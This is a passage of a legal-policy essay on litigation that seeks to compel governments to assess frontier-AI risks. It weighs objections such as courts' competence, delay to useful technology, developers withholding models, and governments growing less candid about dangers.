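In *Hunt*, OpenAI argued that a court could not decide the case "without subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests", according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Hunt replied in his article that he was not comfortable leaving the matter to a president and a Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI. Both arguments also apply to claims against governments. OpenAI's argument is strong against an order banning a model, but much weaker against an order requiring a government to examine a danger. Hunt's argument explains why people turn to the courts,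 but a legislature's failure to act does not by itself give judges the power to act in its place.

A more practical worry is that courts could delay useful technology. The judge may hear mostly about dangers, because the people who might benefit, such as patients who need a drug discovered with AI, will not be in the courtroom. An order to write a national assessment would not itself delay any model, but a duty to assess can later be extended to individual projects. Opponents of roads and housing often use gaps in environmental reviews to hold up projects they dislike for other reasons, and campaigners could do the same with data centres or a hospital's purchase of an AI system. Courts could limit this by applying the duty only to national policy and to decisions about the most capable models, though they could not prevent every opportunistic suit.

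Strict rules might also drive developers abroad or, as the British business secretary has warned, lead them to withhold their models from the country. The evidence that this would happen is still weak, and a developer that wants European customers has a reason to accept some rules. But a small country has less bargaining power than the EU, and its people could lose access to a good model while remaining exposed to attackers who use it elsewhere. This risk is a stronger reason to avoid national limits on models than to avoid protecting hospitals.

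The last objection is that governments will promise less if courts use their promises against them. This matters less for frontier AI than for climate, because governments have so far committed themselves to very little on AI. The greater danger is that they would become less candid about the risks. A government's AI institute might avoid writing down that a model could help someone build a weapon, because a claimant could later quote the sentence in court, and ministers might even decide it was safer not to ask about such risks.

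A ruling that rested mainly on past declarations would give governments a reason to stay silent, since those that had warned most openly would be the easiest to sue. A duty to assess the risks would discourage silence, because a government that said nothing would also be in breach. The association would therefore do well to make the missing assessment its main complaint and use the Seoul statement as supporting evidence.
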